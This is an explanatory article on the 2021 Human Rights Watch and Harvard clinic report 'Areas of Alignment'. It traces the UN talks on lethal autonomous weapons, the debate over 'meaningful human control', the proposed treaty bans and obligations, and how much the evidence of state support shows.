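# "Areas of Alignment" (2021): the Human Rights Watch and Harvard Report on a Killer Robots Treaty

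## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons up to August 2021

*Areas of Alignment* (2021) is a 17-page report on the case for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". Human Rights Watch, an international organisation that investigates abuses and presses governments to end them, published it with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. The report reviews what governments said at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in September 2020. It concludes that most countries in the talks agreed that a new treaty was needed, and that the proposals already had a common outline of bans on some autonomous weapons and rules to keep people in control of the rest. It asks governments to agree in December 2021 to start negotiating or, if that fails, to negotiate elsewhere.

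### The weapons and the objections to them

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human input. This is a working description, since international law has no definition, according to Just Security's *An enduring impasse on autonomous weapons*, an article from autumn 2020. Its example is the loitering munition, which is already in use. After launch, it can circle for several hours, scanning for targets, and then strike without an operator approving that strike. Diplomats in the UN talks use the term LAWS, short for lethal autonomous weapons systems.

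Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) gives the main objections to autonomous weapons. The moral objection is that a machine would decide to kill people without understanding the value of human life. The legal objection is that international humanitarian law (IHL), the laws of war, requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and Human Rights Watch and the clinic do not believe that a machine can make that judgment. They also see a gap in accountability, because it would be legally difficult, and possibly unjust, to hold a person liable for what a system did beyond anyone's control.

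Governments have also raised security concerns. The Arab states warned that the weapons would spread to armed groups. Pakistan argued that states would go to war more readily if they no longer risked their own soldiers. Bruun quotes Pakistan's statement in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter on 2020 in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

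The governments that develop such weapons answered that autonomy can spare civilians. Just Security reports that the United States pointed to munitions that destroy themselves after a set time and to artificial intelligence that identifies objects of interest in imagery, which it said could make forces more aware of civilians on the battlefield. Russia argued that machines remove mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. Supporters of a treaty doubted that anyone outside the armed forces concerned could check these claims about how the weapons perform.

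### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which had 125 states parties in 2021. The convention itself contains general provisions. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, explains that the bans and limits are in five protocols, on weapons such as mines and incendiaries, and that any state party may propose another. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore take the form of a sixth protocol.

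Agreement is difficult because states parties decide by consensus, and a proposal fails if even one of them objects. In the press release for the report, Human Rights Watch (2021) complained that this rule lets a few countries, or a single one, block what most of the others want. But the rule also helps by keeping the main military powers in the talks, since none of them has to fear a result it has not accepted.

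Treaty supporters like to recall that the CCW has acted early before. On 13 October 1995, as Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, records, the convention's first Review Conference adopted a protocol in Vienna against lasers whose purpose is to blind people permanently. No army had yet used one. (A Review Conference is the meeting, held about every five years, at which states parties can give a mandate to negotiate new rules.)

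Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, describes similarities between the debates over blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. The Red Cross had warned that blinding lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and would therefore spread widely. Governments also disagreed then, as they do now, about whether existing law already covered the new weapon. Sweden thought it did but still wanted a protocol, arguing that a general principle cannot settle whether a specific new weapon is legal.

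The precedent shows that the forum can ban a weapon before anyone uses it, but it is a weaker guide to what would happen next. In 1995 even governments that disagreed about the existing law came to want a protocol, and they were dealing with one narrow kind of device. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and many kinds of weapons can have some.

### From informal meetings to the Guiding Principles

States parties agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024) observes that the mandate for these meetings did not indicate what they should produce. At the end of 2016, the fifth Review Conference replaced them with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which, despite its name, is open to every state party. The GGE first met in November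 2017, with a mandate to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", which did not commit states to anything.

The group's August 2018 session showed how the consensus rule works. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists the four options before delegates: a legally binding instrument (in effect a treaty or protocol), a political declaration, more discussion of how existing law applies, or no new legal measures. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States strongly opposed work towards any new measure, whether a treaty or a declaration. According to *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*, by UNA-UK, a member of the campaign for a ban, 88 states took part, and the group approved its report at 1.15 am on the day after the session was due to end. The report's only recommendation was to continue under the same mandate.

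The GGE was able to agree on 11 Guiding Principles, ten drawn up in 2018 and one added in 2019. The annual meeting of states parties endorsed them in November 2019. They affirm that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. The principle added in 2019 is that human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with international law.

Supporters of a treaty did not dispute any of this, but according to Human Rights Watch they complained that the principles restate law that already binds everyone and contain no clear plan for putting it into effect. Sri Lanka told the September 2020 meeting that nobody had meant the principles to be the regulation it wanted, and Algeria called them "not an end in themselves". The 11 principles do not name any weapon that governments may not build. Finland and France, however, thought the principles were ready for governments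 to apply at home.

The GGE's next task was to produce recommendations on the "normative and operational framework" for these weapons in time for the Review Conference of December 2021. This wording obscured the same disagreement. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, wanted the group to work towards a legally binding instrument. Bruun reports that Australia, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States thought this counterproductive and read "framework" as guidance on how to use the weapons.

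### "Meaningful human control"

Much of the argument came to be about the phrase "meaningful human control", which appears in no weapons treaty. Campaigners and disarmament researchers promoted the phrase at the talks, though their own wording varied at first. *Lessons from CCW Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons*, a memorandum by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots for delegates to the May 2014 meeting, describes weapons that would act without "meaningful human intervention". The Human Rights Watch memorandum of 2015 describes the weapons as lacking "meaningful human control".

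Human Rights Watch later defended the wording of "meaningful human control". For "meaningful", it relied on a 2016 paper by Article 36, a British disarmament group, which argued that the word sets a general standard, whereas "appropriate" makes the standard depend on context and "effective" or "sufficient" makes it depend on results. "Control" is broader than "judgment" or "intervention" because it covers both a person's reasoning about an attack and the actions that make the weapon carry out that person's intention. The term also has a history in law, where a commander can be criminally liable for the acts of subordinates under his or her "effective command and control".

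Other governments preferred different words. The United Kingdom and the United States spoke in 2020 of "human–machine teaming". According to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, most delegations wanted "human control" in the GGE's recommendations a year later, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that kept it out. The disagreement over wording reflected a disagreement about the law. France, Japan, Russia and the United States held that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines may even improve compliance. "Judgment" suits that position better than "control" does, because a commander can exercise judgment in deciding to launch a weapon and in setting its limits, yet have no control over it afterwards. The GGE had already agreed by consensus in 2019 that human "judgement"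 was essential to the lawful use of these weapons.

In its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), Russia accepted that humans must keep control of autonomous weapons, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. It rejected the term "meaningful human control" because it had no real place in law and would only politicise the discussion. A count of governments that favour "human control" can therefore include some that want no international rule about it.

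### The meeting of September 2020

The GGE had planned to meet in June and August 2020. The pandemic made this impossible, and states parties disagreed about what to do instead. Most, including France and the United States, were willing to meet online or in a hybrid format. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela objected, citing time differences and unequal access to technology, and Russia wanted to wait until everyone could meet in person. Meanwhile, the chair, Ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, asked governments for written comments on the Guiding Principles and used them to write a paper on points in common. The GGE eventually agreed to hold two hybrid sessions, in September and November.

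Only the September session took place, from the 21st to the 25th, chaired by Ljupcho Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia. Each delegation could have one person in the room, as Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Maintaining momentum during the pandemic* explains, and others joined online. The eight earlier meetings had drawn an average of 90 states, but this one drew 56. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene* attributes the drop to registration having opened only days before. Human Rights Watch says that 56 of the CCW's 125 states parties attended. The campaign's list of participants includes Egypt, which had signed the convention but was not a party, so the correct number of states parties is 55.

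The delegates made no decisions. Austria, Chile and Costa Rica said it was time to negotiate a treaty, while France, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States called that premature. Chile listed what it saw as the points of agreement, including the need for binding rules. Most delegations welcomed the attempt, but not all accepted the list. Human Rights Watch took part in the talks as well as observing them. Its staff member Mary Wareham delivered the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2020), in which she told delegates that everything depended on whether existing law was sufficient.

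Russia had sent written comments but, for the first time since the GGE began, did not attend. At the final session, Chile's delegate remarked, "The bear that's not in the room needs to be in the room". The delegate was right, because the GGE works by consensus. Bruun concludes that nobody can assume Russia shared whatever common ground the others found.

The dispute over format then spread to the whole convention. Russia insisted that the September meeting had "no official status", a position it set out in a paper of 13 April 2021. According to Human Rights Watch, disagreement over this helped bring about the last-minute postponement of the CCW's annual meeting in November 2020. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, mentions only Covid-19 on its page *2020 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*. Both explanations can be true, since health restrictions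 impeded an ordinary meeting and Russia objected to the alternative. Bruun says only that some states, Russia in particular, may have exploited the pandemic to halt the process.

Gjorgjinski's summary of the September meeting is dated 19 April 2021, six days after the Russian paper. He drew on the debate and on 30 written submissions, but the text contains his personal observations and the GGE never adopted it. Russia also contested the summary's status, and UNODA lists a separate Russian paper on the question. The summary's status matters here because *Areas of Alignment* repeatedly cites it as evidence of what states thought.

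Also in April, states parties at last agreed in writing on a programme of work, dates for 2021 and office-holders. Ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve of Belgium took over the GGE and held informal consultations online from 28 June to 2 July. By then the group had used five of the 20 meeting days planned for 2020 and 2021, or none, in Russia's view. Some governments were losing patience. In July New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, said the talks "are not delivering" and suggested concerned countries design something better together.

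### The authors and their earlier work

Human Rights Watch and the clinic came to the September meeting with their own treaty outline. They had prepared the key elements of a treaty that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published in November 2019. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign, which by 2021 was a coalition of more than 180 non-governmental organisations in 67 countries. In August 2020 Human Rights Watch followed with *Stopping Killer Robots*, a survey of countries' positions on a ban and on human control. *Stopping Killer Robots* states in its introduction that all countries have a duty to ban fully autonomous weapons.

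*New Weapons, Proven Precedent* came out in October 2020, a month after the Geneva meeting. In it, Human Rights Watch and the clinic looked for a model for each of the 2019 treaty elements in existing treaties, among them the Mine Ban Treaty and the Arms Trade Treaty, and in published principles for artificial intelligence. They wanted to show that negotiators would not have to start from nothing. They also urged governments to state their positions on what a treaty should contain, and *Areas of Alignment* in effect analyzes the positions governments had stated by 2021.

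In 2021 Bonnie Docherty worked for both institutions: she researched arms for Human Rights Watch and was an associate director at the Harvard clinic, where she was responsible for its work on armed conflict. She had argued for the treaty elements under her own name in a paper written for a seminar in Rio de Janeiro and published in 2020, and she spoke for the new report when it appeared. This continuity gave the two institutions detailed knowledge of the talks. It also meant that when they found governments' statements in line with the proposed elements, they were comparing those statements with their own text.

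The clinic's copy of *Areas of Alignment* is dated July 2021. Human Rights Watch released the report on 2 August, and the next day the GGE opened its first formal session in almost a year.

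## What the report says a treaty should contain

*Areas of Alignment* follows Human Rights Watch and the clinic's own treaty outline, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019). The outline proposes a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, bans on certain weapons, and positive obligations for weapons the bans don't cover. The report goes through these in turn and matches each with governments' statements.

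The treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor inputs, including some already in service. In a question-and-answer version of *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), Docherty discusses Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx, which detect incoming rockets or missiles and shoot them down. She thought the treaty would be unlikely to restrict either, because they operate within tight limits, attack munitions rather than people, and allow a person to override them. The wide scope is meant to make states assess every such system, so that no dangerous one escapes the rules.

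Human Rights Watch first argues that the rules belong in a treaty. Pakistan called a legally binding instrument the "strongest and most favored option", and Chile and Venezuela also saw advantages in one over a political declaration or a set of best practices. Docherty argues that the drafters of IHL wrote for humans and could not foresee full autonomy. A treaty could ban developing and producing a weapon as well as using it. Existing law requires reviews of new weapons. But Moyes (2019), in *Target Profiles*, a discussion paper for the group Article 36, points out that a review only checks a weapon against existing rules, and no explicit rule covers a weapon that develops its own criteria for a target.

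### The general obligation

The treaty's central rule would require states to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force". Governments could rely on it when a more specific provision was unclear or incomplete. Human Rights Watch had found a model for this rule in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times, and later articles apply that principle through specific rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

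The obligation governs the use of force rather than a kind of device. Human Rights Watch prefers this approach because negotiators cannot predict every future technology. "Use of force" is also a term in human rights law, so the rule would bind police forces as well as armies. It would also cover algorithms at every stage of targeting, which matters because modern armed forces spread the decisions behind an attack over many people and machines.

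The last two advantages may be hard to secure. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) considers only hostilities in armed conflict, in keeping with the CCW's mandate, which suggests that a rule on policing would fit awkwardly into a CCW protocol. There is also a tension in how the proposal treats software that recommends a target to a pilot, who then drops an ordinary bomb on it. Human Rights Watch evidently wants the general obligation to cover such software, but the treaty as the campaign outlined it applies to weapons that both select and engage targets from sensor data, and an ordinary bomb doesn't do either of those things.

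Several governments made statements close to the proposed rule. Austria wanted early negotiations on an instrument "ensuring meaningful human control over critical functions", chiefly the selection and engagement of targets. Pakistan wanted such control "at all stages and times". Italy argued that only human judgment can make the assessments that IHL requires in a specific environment. Colombia and Ireland saw human control as a way to ensure accountability, and Ireland also linked it to ethics.

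Countries differed on what people should control. Mexico and Sweden referred to control over the use of force, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots does. Most delegations that addressed the question referred to control over weapons systems, often over their whole life cycle, and Argentina, Costa Rica and South Africa wanted control over both. Human Rights Watch accepts that an obligation to control weapons systems would help too. The choice would still affect what the treaty requires, because control over a weapon can start with its design and testing, while control over force concerns how people use whatever weapon they have.

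### The two prohibitions

The bans would cover weapons whose design makes them unacceptable, however carefully anyone uses them. Human Rights Watch argues that clear bans are easier to monitor and enforce. Such bans also stigmatize a weapon, which can influence armed groups and countries that never join the treaty.

The first ban covers weapons that "by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control". An example is a complex system whose machine-learning algorithms would produce unpredictable or inexplicable effects. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also had in mind systems whose critical parameters can change without human authorisation. In Geneva, Chile proposed a prohibition on weapons "that cannot be controlled by humans". Sri Lanka argued that nobody can expect a machine to replicate the considered decisions on distinction, proportionality and precautions that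 a human can make in a specific conflict.

Chile's wording is narrower than the campaign's. Someone who can switch a weapon on and off may still lack meaningful control over it, and Docherty specifically says that flipping a switch is not enough. Article 36's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis* (2021) criticises a similar formula, under which governments would reject only systems designed to operate outside any human control. Anyone is unlikely to develop such a system deliberately, so a ban in those terms would prohibit almost nothing.

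The reference to machine learning raises the opposite worry, that the ban could cover too much. Docherty gives systems that apply force based on machine learning as an example of weapons too complex for their users to understand. Read broadly, this could include any weapon that uses trained image recognition. A policy note by Article 36 (2019) is more exact and would apply the ban where machine learning has built the target criteria in a way that leaves commanders not knowing what will trigger an attack. Moyes explains that the objects such a system mistakes for targets may not resemble a target in any way a person could see, so a commander cannot anticipate the mistakes.

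The second ban is on weapons that use target profiles to represent people. A target profile is a pattern of sensor data, such as heat, sound or weight, that a weapon takes to represent a target. In Moyes's simplest example, an anti-personnel mine explodes under any weight above 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine under any weight above 150 kg. The profile only approximates what the users want to hit. They lay the anti-personnel mine for enemy soldiers, but a civilian or an animal can set it off.

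Human Rights Watch objects that killing people on the basis of such data violates their dignity and dehumanises violence. Sri Lanka likewise saw the main question as whether a machine should decide if a person lives or dies, "irrespective of how precise the target may be". Moyes adds practical objections. A person can stop being a lawful target by surrendering or being badly wounded, but would still match a profile of a human body. A profile of "enemy combatants" would have to rely on appearance or behaviour, which civilians may share, and biased training data could make some groups more likely to be targeted than others.

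The second ban, on weapons that target people, would apply even to a weapon under meaningful human control. The wording of this proposal became firmer between 2019, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that the treaty "could" prohibit such weapons, and 2021, when Human Rights Watch wrote that it "should".

Chile proposed banning weapons "that make life-or-death decisions", which may go further than the second ban. An autonomous weapon that attacks a tank is likely to kill the crew, and one could reasonably call that a life-or-death decision. The second ban would not cover the attack, because the weapon's target profile describes a vehicle. Moyes similarly separates his case against profiling people from an objection to all harm to people. Article 36 accordingly supports a ban on targeting people but stresses that it is not enough to deal with autonomous weapons as a whole.

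### Positive obligations for the remaining weapons

An army could misuse a weapon that neither ban covers, for instance by leaving it active for days over a large area. The positive obligations would require states to maintain meaningful human control whenever they use such weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots suggested requiring operators to understand a system before they activate it, setting minimum standards for predictability and reliability, and limiting where and for how long a system may operate. It left the details to negotiators and proposed no figures.

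Docherty argues that rules for using some autonomous weapons would not weaken the bans by creating exceptions, since the rules apply only to weapons that the bans do not cover. Human Rights Watch adds that the rules could adapt to technology the drafters had not foreseen.

Cuba proposed regulating machines more strictly the more autonomous and lethal they are. Argentina wanted to restrict weapons' capacity for self-learning. According to the chair's summary, several delegations considered it relevant to limit a system's operating time, its range, and the functions it may perform autonomously. The summary also mentions understanding the machine and its surroundings, being able to intervene, and exercising control close in time to the attack.

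These proposals draw the line between regulation and prohibition in different places. Cuba's scale alone does not determine the point at which a weapon becomes unacceptable. Argentina would restrict self-learning, while the campaign would ban any weapon whose learning could change its critical parameters without a person's approval.

Some governments with different aims supported limits. China called for a legally binding instrument with regulations and suggested the blinding-laser protocol as a model. The United States opposed a treaty but accepted some limits on use. The American statement on *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020) would require feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians, which "may include" warnings to air traffic and shipping, monitoring of the weapon, and self-destruct mechanisms. These precautions are close in substance to what the campaign wanted, but the statement makes no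 particular one compulsory, and each armed force would have to judge what was feasible.

### What makes control meaningful

All of these rules depend on what "meaningful human control" requires. Human Rights Watch describes components of control rather than giving a one-sentence definition. It takes these components from the 2019 elements and groups them as decision-making, technical and operational. Each component contributes to control, but none is enough alone.

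**Decision-making components.** Explainability means that people understand how a system works, including what it might identify as a target. Argentina wanted the personnel who activate and monitor a weapon to know its characteristics precisely and to be able to explain its errors afterwards. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines. If the makers test it only on armoured vehicles, a commander may believe it attacks only those and send it into an area with civilian traffic.

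Situational awareness means understanding the place where the attack may happen. Chile argued that the proportionality test requires a person to assess the specific situation. Spain said of decisions in unforeseen circumstances that "we cannot leave these situations in the hands of LAWS". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had also listed sufficient time for deliberation as a component, but the 2021 report cites no government in support of it.

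**Technical components.** A weapon is predictable if it operates as people expect, and reliable if it operates consistently. A weapon that makes the same unexpected mistake every time is reliable in this sense but not predictable. Austria considered both properties crucial to compliance with international humanitarian law because they help people estimate the effects of an attack.

A system should also be able to relay information to its operator. France listed communication links throughout a weapon's deployment among its six measures for human-machine interaction, and Finland thought such links help a weapon operate as intended. The operator should then be able to intervene. Ireland, citing a paper it had written with eight other states, wanted people to be able to interrupt or deactivate a weapon's autonomous functions and to prevent it from redefining its mission without human validation.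 Argentina wanted operators to be able to abort at any point. Intervention usually requires a working link, which an enemy may be able to jam.

Human Rights Watch cites Article 36's warning that states should not imagine that a simple technological fix can provide meaningful human control. Article 36 (2020) had told the September meeting that states should prohibit certain configurations and have a duty to ensure control over the rest. An earlier example from Moyes supports the warning. Some participants in the talks had suggested a weapon that would hold its fire on detecting an ambulance. Under IHL, however, an attacker must presume that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. A weapon that spares only what it recognises as protected would instead require civilians to make themselves recognisable to a sensor.

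**Operational components** are limits on when and where a weapon can operate and what it can attack. Countries including Belgium, Germany and Switzerland supported limits on time and area. Docherty explains that the longer and more widely a weapon operates, the more likely it is that what its users knew when they activated it is out of date. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots distinguishes between how long the operation lasts and how much time passes between a person's legal assessment and the strike. A weapon that operates for only ten minutes may still rely on an assessment made the day before.

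Limits on targets could restrict a weapon to attacking military equipment. This component overlaps with the second ban, since several governments did not want autonomous weapons to select people as targets at all. The chair's summary adds that biased data may reinforce social biases, including gender and racial biases.

Negotiators can use the list to see what to discuss, but a commander cannot use it to judge how much of each component is enough. It does not specify, for example, whether a very short flight could make up for the lack of a communication link. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots left open which components a treaty should make compulsory. Docherty defends the open standard by comparing it with "effective control" in existing law, which courts, governments and legal commentators have clarified over time. This is a fair answer for a court judging a past attack, but it is less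 useful to an engineer who must decide now whether a design is legal.

### One munition in three versions

This example is hypothetical and comes from none of these documents. An army has a loitering munition that attacks radar emitters. An operator sends it to a set area for one hour, where it strikes any emitter whose signal matches its profile, without further human approval. Sari (2026) names the Israeli Harpy and HAROP as existing loitering munitions.

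Neither ban would normally cover this munition, because its profile describes equipment and stays fixed during the flight. An operator who understands the profile can have meaningful control if the limits are tight enough. The positive obligations would require the operator to know which other radars match the profile, such as one at a civilian airport, and to check whether any are in the area. The one-hour limit leaves less time for the situation to change, and a link would let the operator call off the attack if it did. If the army sent the same munition over a whole province for a week, it would probably breach the positive obligations, although the weapon itself would remain legal.

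Suppose the army gives the munition a camera and sets it to recognise people. The second ban would then apply, despite the one-hour limit, the small area and the operator's ability to abort. Choosing an area with only enemy soldiers in it would not help either. A surrendering soldier could still match the profile, and the objection that a machine should not kill people on the basis of sensor data would remain even if everyone there were a lawful target.

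In a third version, the munition starts with the radar profile but, after collecting signals for an hour in flight, adds a type of emitter that nobody has approved. The first ban covers this because the operator's legal judgment at launch was about different targets. If the revised profile included people, the second ban would apply too. Moyes has no objection to changing profiles between uses if people have approved the new profile and the commander understands it. The army could therefore collect the signals, have specialists review them, and load a new profile before the next flight.

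All three versions could look identical from the outside, so an inspector would need access to the software, or to records of its use, to tell a legal munition from a banned one. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called for detailed verification measures or cooperative compliance mechanisms but did not explain how either would work for software, which armed forces have strong reasons to keep secret.

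### The three recommendations

Human Rights Watch recommended that CCW states parties use the December 2021 Review Conference to agree on a mandate to negotiate and swiftly adopt a legally binding instrument. If the conference failed to do so, they should pursue one outside the CCW. The instrument should prohibit weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control or that target people, and include positive obligations to keep all other autonomous weapons under such control.

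The second recommendation was more than a precaution, because in February 2020 Docherty already doubted that the CCW would produce a protocol and had written that a strong treaty would probably require leaving it. States could negotiate through the UN General Assembly, where they had adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. Willing governments could also set up their own negotiations, as they had for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Either way, no single country could veto the text. The military powers that had opposed a mandate could still refuse to join, so the plan relied heavily on Docherty's expectation that a treaty would also influence countries outside it.

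## How much agreement the evidence shows

Human Rights Watch and the clinic worked from UN recordings of the September 2020 meeting, their own notes of the speeches, governments' written submissions and the chair's summary. They matched these sources to their own 2019 treaty elements, a method that was much better at finding agreement than disagreement. *Areas of Alignment* includes delegations that mentioned human control but opposed a treaty in its count for control, and it doesn't count opponents. The United States is the only country it identifies as not supporting a treaty.

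The two organisations knew of other countries that objected to starting work on a treaty. *Shared Concerns, Desire for Human Control Should Spur Regulation*, an October 2020 press release from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, lists France, India, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States as having called any move towards a new treaty "premature".

### What the counts cover

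Human Rights Watch gives three main counts, all minimums. The table compares them with the 46 states that spoke and the CCW's 125 states parties.

| What states said in September 2020 | States | Share of speakers | Share of states parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the term "human control" | 30 | 65% | 24% |
| Referred to "meaningful human control" | 16 | 35% | 13% |
| Objected to machines making life-and-death decisions | 13 | 28% | 10% |

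The figure of 46 speakers is plausible. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) lists 41 states but doesn't name the speakers in one debate on 22 September, and Human Rights Watch's notes add New Zealand and Norway from that day. The 30 include Egypt, which had signed but not ratified the convention, so the number of states parties is 29. Iraq also endorsed human control on behalf of the Arab Group, which had 12 states parties. Two of them, Algeria and Jordan, were already among the 30, so counting the group brings the total to 39, or 31% of all states parties.

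The count of 16 covers states that mentioned meaningful human control as a term "they or others embraced", so it could include a state whose delegate merely acknowledged that other countries liked the term. The count is still more cautious than the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' description of the same meeting, which said that "almost all states agreed" on the need for meaningful human control.

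### Whether a majority wanted a treaty

Human Rights Watch claims in the report's introduction that "a majority of CCW states parties agree on the need for a new treaty", but gives no count or source. The CCW has 125 states parties, so a majority is 63. Only 55 attended the September 2020 meeting, so it could not have shown majority support even if all of them had asked for a treaty.

The claim probably rests on statements by groups of countries. In September 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that more than 65 states parties had endorsed group statements calling for a legally binding instrument. That is just over half of the states parties. The most important group was the Non-Aligned Movement. The Campaign's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Policy Brief* (2020) quotes the movement's call for an instrument "stipulating prohibitions and regulations". It also cites a group of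 African states that in 2018 wanted negotiations "at the earliest". The Arab Group adds little to the total because its members also belong to the Non-Aligned Movement.

A group's statement is weaker evidence of a government's position than the government's own statement. India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, yet it called a treaty premature. If the majority consisted of 66 states parties, four of them sharing India's view would be enough to end it. In December 2021, UNA-UK also counted 66 countries that had explicitly called for a binding instrument before New Zealand did, though some of them may be outside the CCW.

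The majority for some kind of treaty therefore seems real but narrow, and far fewer governments had asked for a ban. In the press release for the report, Human Rights Watch lists 31, including Egypt, and notes that China wanted to ban only the use of the weapons.

### From "human control" to a legal duty

Human Rights Watch says many states implicitly supported a legal duty of human control by stressing control and asking for a treaty in the same speech. That inference is fair for those states. Peru, for instance, wanted negotiations on an instrument to "guarantee meaningful human control".

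The inference fails for states that wanted control but no treaty. Human Rights Watch counted India, Japan and the Netherlands among the 16, but Bruun reports that all three opposed starting treaty negotiations at that same meeting, as did France, which is among the 30. Bruun also reports that in 2021 two more of the 30 had not backed a treaty. Switzerland did not support a legally binding instrument, and Turkey was one of the countries that warned, to varying degrees, against premature regulation. At least six of the 30 were therefore not asking for the treaty that the count seems to support.

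India's objection was mainly about timing. In a statement to the GGE, it favoured binding instruments in arms control as a matter of principle, but thought that "much more work is required" before negotiations could be meaningful. It was ready to support a politically binding instrument based on the Guiding Principles. One could read this as a request to postpone negotiations, although India (2025) was still questioning the wording of human control five years after the meeting, noting that the GGE had agreed on "human judgement".

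Japan is harder to count as a supporter, because it had opposed treaty negotiations and also held that international humanitarian law does not explicitly require human involvement. The legal view alone would not rule out support, since a government could hold it and want a treaty to add the requirement.

Bruun found agreement in 2020 that human control is a means of complying with international humanitarian law, that it depends heavily on context, and that states can implement it through various national measures. A defence ministry could accept all of this and conclude that its own training and weapons reviews were enough.

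### From a duty of control to a ban

Human Rights Watch argues that requiring meaningful human control is "effectively equivalent to prohibiting systems that lack such control". It therefore treats support for control as implicit support for the first ban, which covers systems without that control.

The argument is sound as far as use is concerned. If the law requires meaningful human control whenever anyone uses force, it is unlawful to use a weapon that nobody can control. But the proposed ban would also cover development and production. Under the duty alone, an army could build and store such weapons, as it could under China's proposal to ban only their use. The two organisations' own outline includes both a duty and a ban, partly because they think a ban is easier to monitor and carries more stigma. Those reasons would make little sense if the duty and the ban were equivalent.

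There was some evidence of agreement against banning types of weapon. According to Bruun, states in September 2020 could agree that limits should apply to how people use autonomous weapons and not to the technology itself. That conclusion fits the positive obligations better than it fits a ban on inherently unacceptable weapons.

The chair's summary supports Human Rights Watch better, because it records an "emerging consensus" that fully autonomous weapons beyond human control cannot comply with IHL. Yet a government could agree with this and still see no need for a new ban, since existing law already forbids the use of a weapon that cannot comply with it. Bruun writes that in 2021 consensus seemed to be forming on prohibiting weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The GGE also considered a ban on weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control, but did not agree on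 the details.

### From moral concern to a ban on targeting people

The evidence is weakest for the second ban, on weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch says in one passage that 13 states objected to "the use of autonomous weapons systems against people", and in another that the same states had serious concerns about delegating life-and-death decisions. These positions differ, because a government could agree with Austria that humans must stay in control of decisions about life and death, yet think a commander satisfies that by choosing the target type, the area and the time. Human Rights Watch quotes only one of the 13, Chile, as proposing to ban weapons that make such decisions, and says this takes the concerns to their "logical conclusion".

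France, one of the 13, did not draw that conclusion. France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021) proposes that states give up "fully" autonomous lethal weapons. These can act without any human supervision, setting their own objectives or changing their mission without approval. The paper proposes only regulation for "partially" autonomous weapons, to which commanders assign tasks such as identifying and engaging targets within a set framework. France thought these could bring "important operational benefits". The paper does not propose a ban on targeting people.

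Human Rights Watch would ban both versions of the loitering munition in the example. France would probably give up the version that adds targets nobody has approved, but it could keep the one with a camera that recognises people if commanders set the limits and the other safeguards were in place.

France went further in September 2021, when the GGE was discussing a proposal to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects. Bruun lists France and Switzerland, also one of the 13, among the delegations that argued the limit was not legally feasible. Argentina, another of the 13, supported the limit, as did Palestine and the Philippines. The 13 states counted as having moral concerns therefore included governments that soon disagreed about the proposal.

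### The case for relying on existing law

The United States, Russia and Israel held that IHL already governs autonomous weapons. In *Agenda item 5(a)*, its statement to the September meeting, the United States agreed that "much more work can be done on IHL" and said that understanding how the law applies was critical to implementing the other Guiding Principles. On this view, governments should first work out what the law requires of a new weapon, because a treaty written too early could forbid weapons that would have reduced harm to civilians.

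The three governments wanted different outcomes. Bruun reports that in 2021 the United States promoted a code of conduct and argued that autonomous weapons could sometimes improve on ethical standards because they are accurate and protect people from combat. Russia considered existing law sufficient and opposed new rules, but would accept a non-binding manual or a compendium of the relevant law. Bruun cites Israel, along with Australia, Portugal and the United Kingdom, as an example of a state that thought positive obligations and a clarification of existing law would be enough.

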